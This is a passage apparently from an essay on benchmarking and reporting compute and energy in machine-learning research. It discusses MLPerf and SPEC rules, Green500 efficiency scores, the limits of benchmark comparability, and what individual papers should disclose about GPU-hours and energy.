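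MLCommons publishes reference code for each task, which submitters may rewrite to suit their hardware. In the closed division they must keep the reference model and training method, so the results compare hardware and software. In the open division they may change the model or the method, as long as they reach the target. Submitters also share their code, and rival companies check it for rule violations before the results come out.

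### Adding energy

SPEC and MLCommons both made energy measurements optional. To report energy under SPEC's rules, testers must use an independent power analyser, and SPEC's tools check that voltage and temperature stay within limits. SPEC accepts estimates of speed if testers label them, but it forbids estimates of energy, because chips of the same type vary too much in the power they draw. It also bars energy results from rented cloud machines. Few of the energy figures in AI papers would meet SPEC's rules, since most come from software trackers or rated power.

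MLPerf submitters can report the energy a system used to reach the quality target alongside the time it took. The energy figure covers everything the system did to reach the target, not only the arithmetic. Energy reporting began slowly. Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that rents out AI computers, published the first power results for training in June 2024. Lenovo submitted its first power results for training a year later, in a round with 20 submitting organisations.

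The Green500 has ranked supercomputers by energy efficiency since 2007. It divides a machine's speed on LINPACK, a program that solves large systems of equations, by the power it draws. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 20 megawatts scores 50 billion FLOP/s per watt, or 50 billion FLOP per joule. The ranking is fair for LINPACK because every machine runs the same kind of calculation. But LINPACK mostly runs regular loops of 64-bit arithmetic, while processors training neural networks mostly use shorter numbers and often wait for data from memory. Using a machine's Green500 score to convert a training run's FLOP into kilowatt-hours could therefore give a figure that is far off.

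### What did comparability cost?

Comparable results exist only for the tasks chosen for a benchmark. NVIDIA (2026) published results for seven tasks from the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training. Four are below, with GPU-hours calculated from the number of chips and the running time.

| Task | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
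| FLUX.1, an image generator | 512 | 17.1 | 146 |
| Llama 2 70B, light fine-tuning | 512 | 0.4 | 3 |

A researcher with a new kind of classifier has no task to enter in the closed division. The tasks are also short. Meta's training of its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 32,000 times as many GPU-hours as the benchmark run of the same name, and the newer, faster chips in the benchmark run explain only a small part of the gap. The benchmark measures how fast a system does a few minutes of Llama training, not the compute needed to develop a model.

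Ranking by time also favours companies with more chips. A company that doubles its chips and cuts its time by 40% moves up the ranking while using 20% more GPU-hours. Fixed tests become less useful as computers improve. Johnson complained about papers that carefully ranked programs even though they all finished within a second and the differences no longer mattered. The fine-tuning task in the table now takes 24 seconds.

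Few organisations can take part in MLPerf Training. MLCommons lists 24 submitting organisations for June 2026, nearly all of them chip makers, computer makers and cloud companies, and none of them universities. The November 2025 round had 20, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), including the University of Florida and a joint entry by two companies that also entered separately. By comparison, the CVPR conference alone received 16,092 papers in 2026. Even the travelling salesman challenge, which required only a benchmark run on the entrants' own machines, attracted 15 research groups. Its organisers wrote directly to researchers in one busy branch of the field but received little in return.

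These companies enter because the results help them sell their products. Researchers writing papers have no such motive. Competing seriously means paying engineers to tune thousands of chips for a two-minute run, which would be unreasonable for researchers with four GPUs.

The benchmarks don't measure development compute. MLPerf times only the runs that reach the target, leaving out the weeks of trial and error beforehand. SPEC describes a base result as suitable for users who would rather not spend time on tuning, but it doesn't ask testers how long they spent tuning for a peak result. Johnson's rule would include tuning time in the total, which neither benchmark does.

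### What carries over to a single paper?

Benchmark organisers can fix the task, the data, the target and the number of runs, and have testers disclose the rest. A paper's figure comes from one project, on whatever machines the team had, and nobody will produce it again. Since papers don't share a fixed setup, each has to disclose everything that matters: the type and number of chips, the number format, the software, the counting method, what the total includes and whether it was measured or estimated. Johnson advised having programs write the machine, date, version and settings into their output, so that nobody has to remember them when a reviewer asks a year later.

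Disclosure doesn't make two papers' figures comparable in the way that two MLPerf results are. Johnson ranked three ways to compare a new program with an old one. The best is to run the original code on one's own machine, the next best is to reimplement the old method and run that, and the worst is to compare one's results with the published times. He still thought the worst option was better than no comparison.

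He also distinguished papers that mainly conclude that one program beats another from papers that try to explain how a method behaves. He called the first kind more like product testing than science. Compute figures can be divided in a similar way, into those used to rank methods and those that record how much compute was used.

| | Figure for ranking | Figure for the record |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Claiming that one method needs less energy than another | Planning a replication, adding up emissions, following trends |
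| Conditions | The same for both methods | Whatever they were, stated in full |
| Number of runs | Several, with the spread | The runs that took place |
| Estimates | Only if the error is much smaller than the gap | Acceptable if labelled |

If authors report that a whole project took 350 GPU-hours, a reader can judge whether it would fit on a single machine, even though another team's 350 GPU-hours might represent a different amount of computation. That difference matters when authors claim to be more efficient than somebody else. They then need to run both methods on the same machines to the same accuracy, and it is reasonable to expect that work of them because they chose to make the claim.

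Readers will still rank papers by figures meant only for the record. Those rankings are reliable when the gaps are large. The largest Llama 3.1 model's emissions were 360 times BLOOM's, far beyond the tenfold difference Johnson and McGeoch wanted to see before drawing conclusions. Rankings based on smaller gaps are unreliable, and a warning in the text may not help, because people copy numbers without the text around them, as happened with Strubell and colleagues' architecture-search figure. Bailey's guidelines ask authors to make sure that abstracts, figures and tables are not misleading even when they appear alone. For compute, that means writing "350 GPU-hours, A100, whole project, from scheduler logs" in the table itself.
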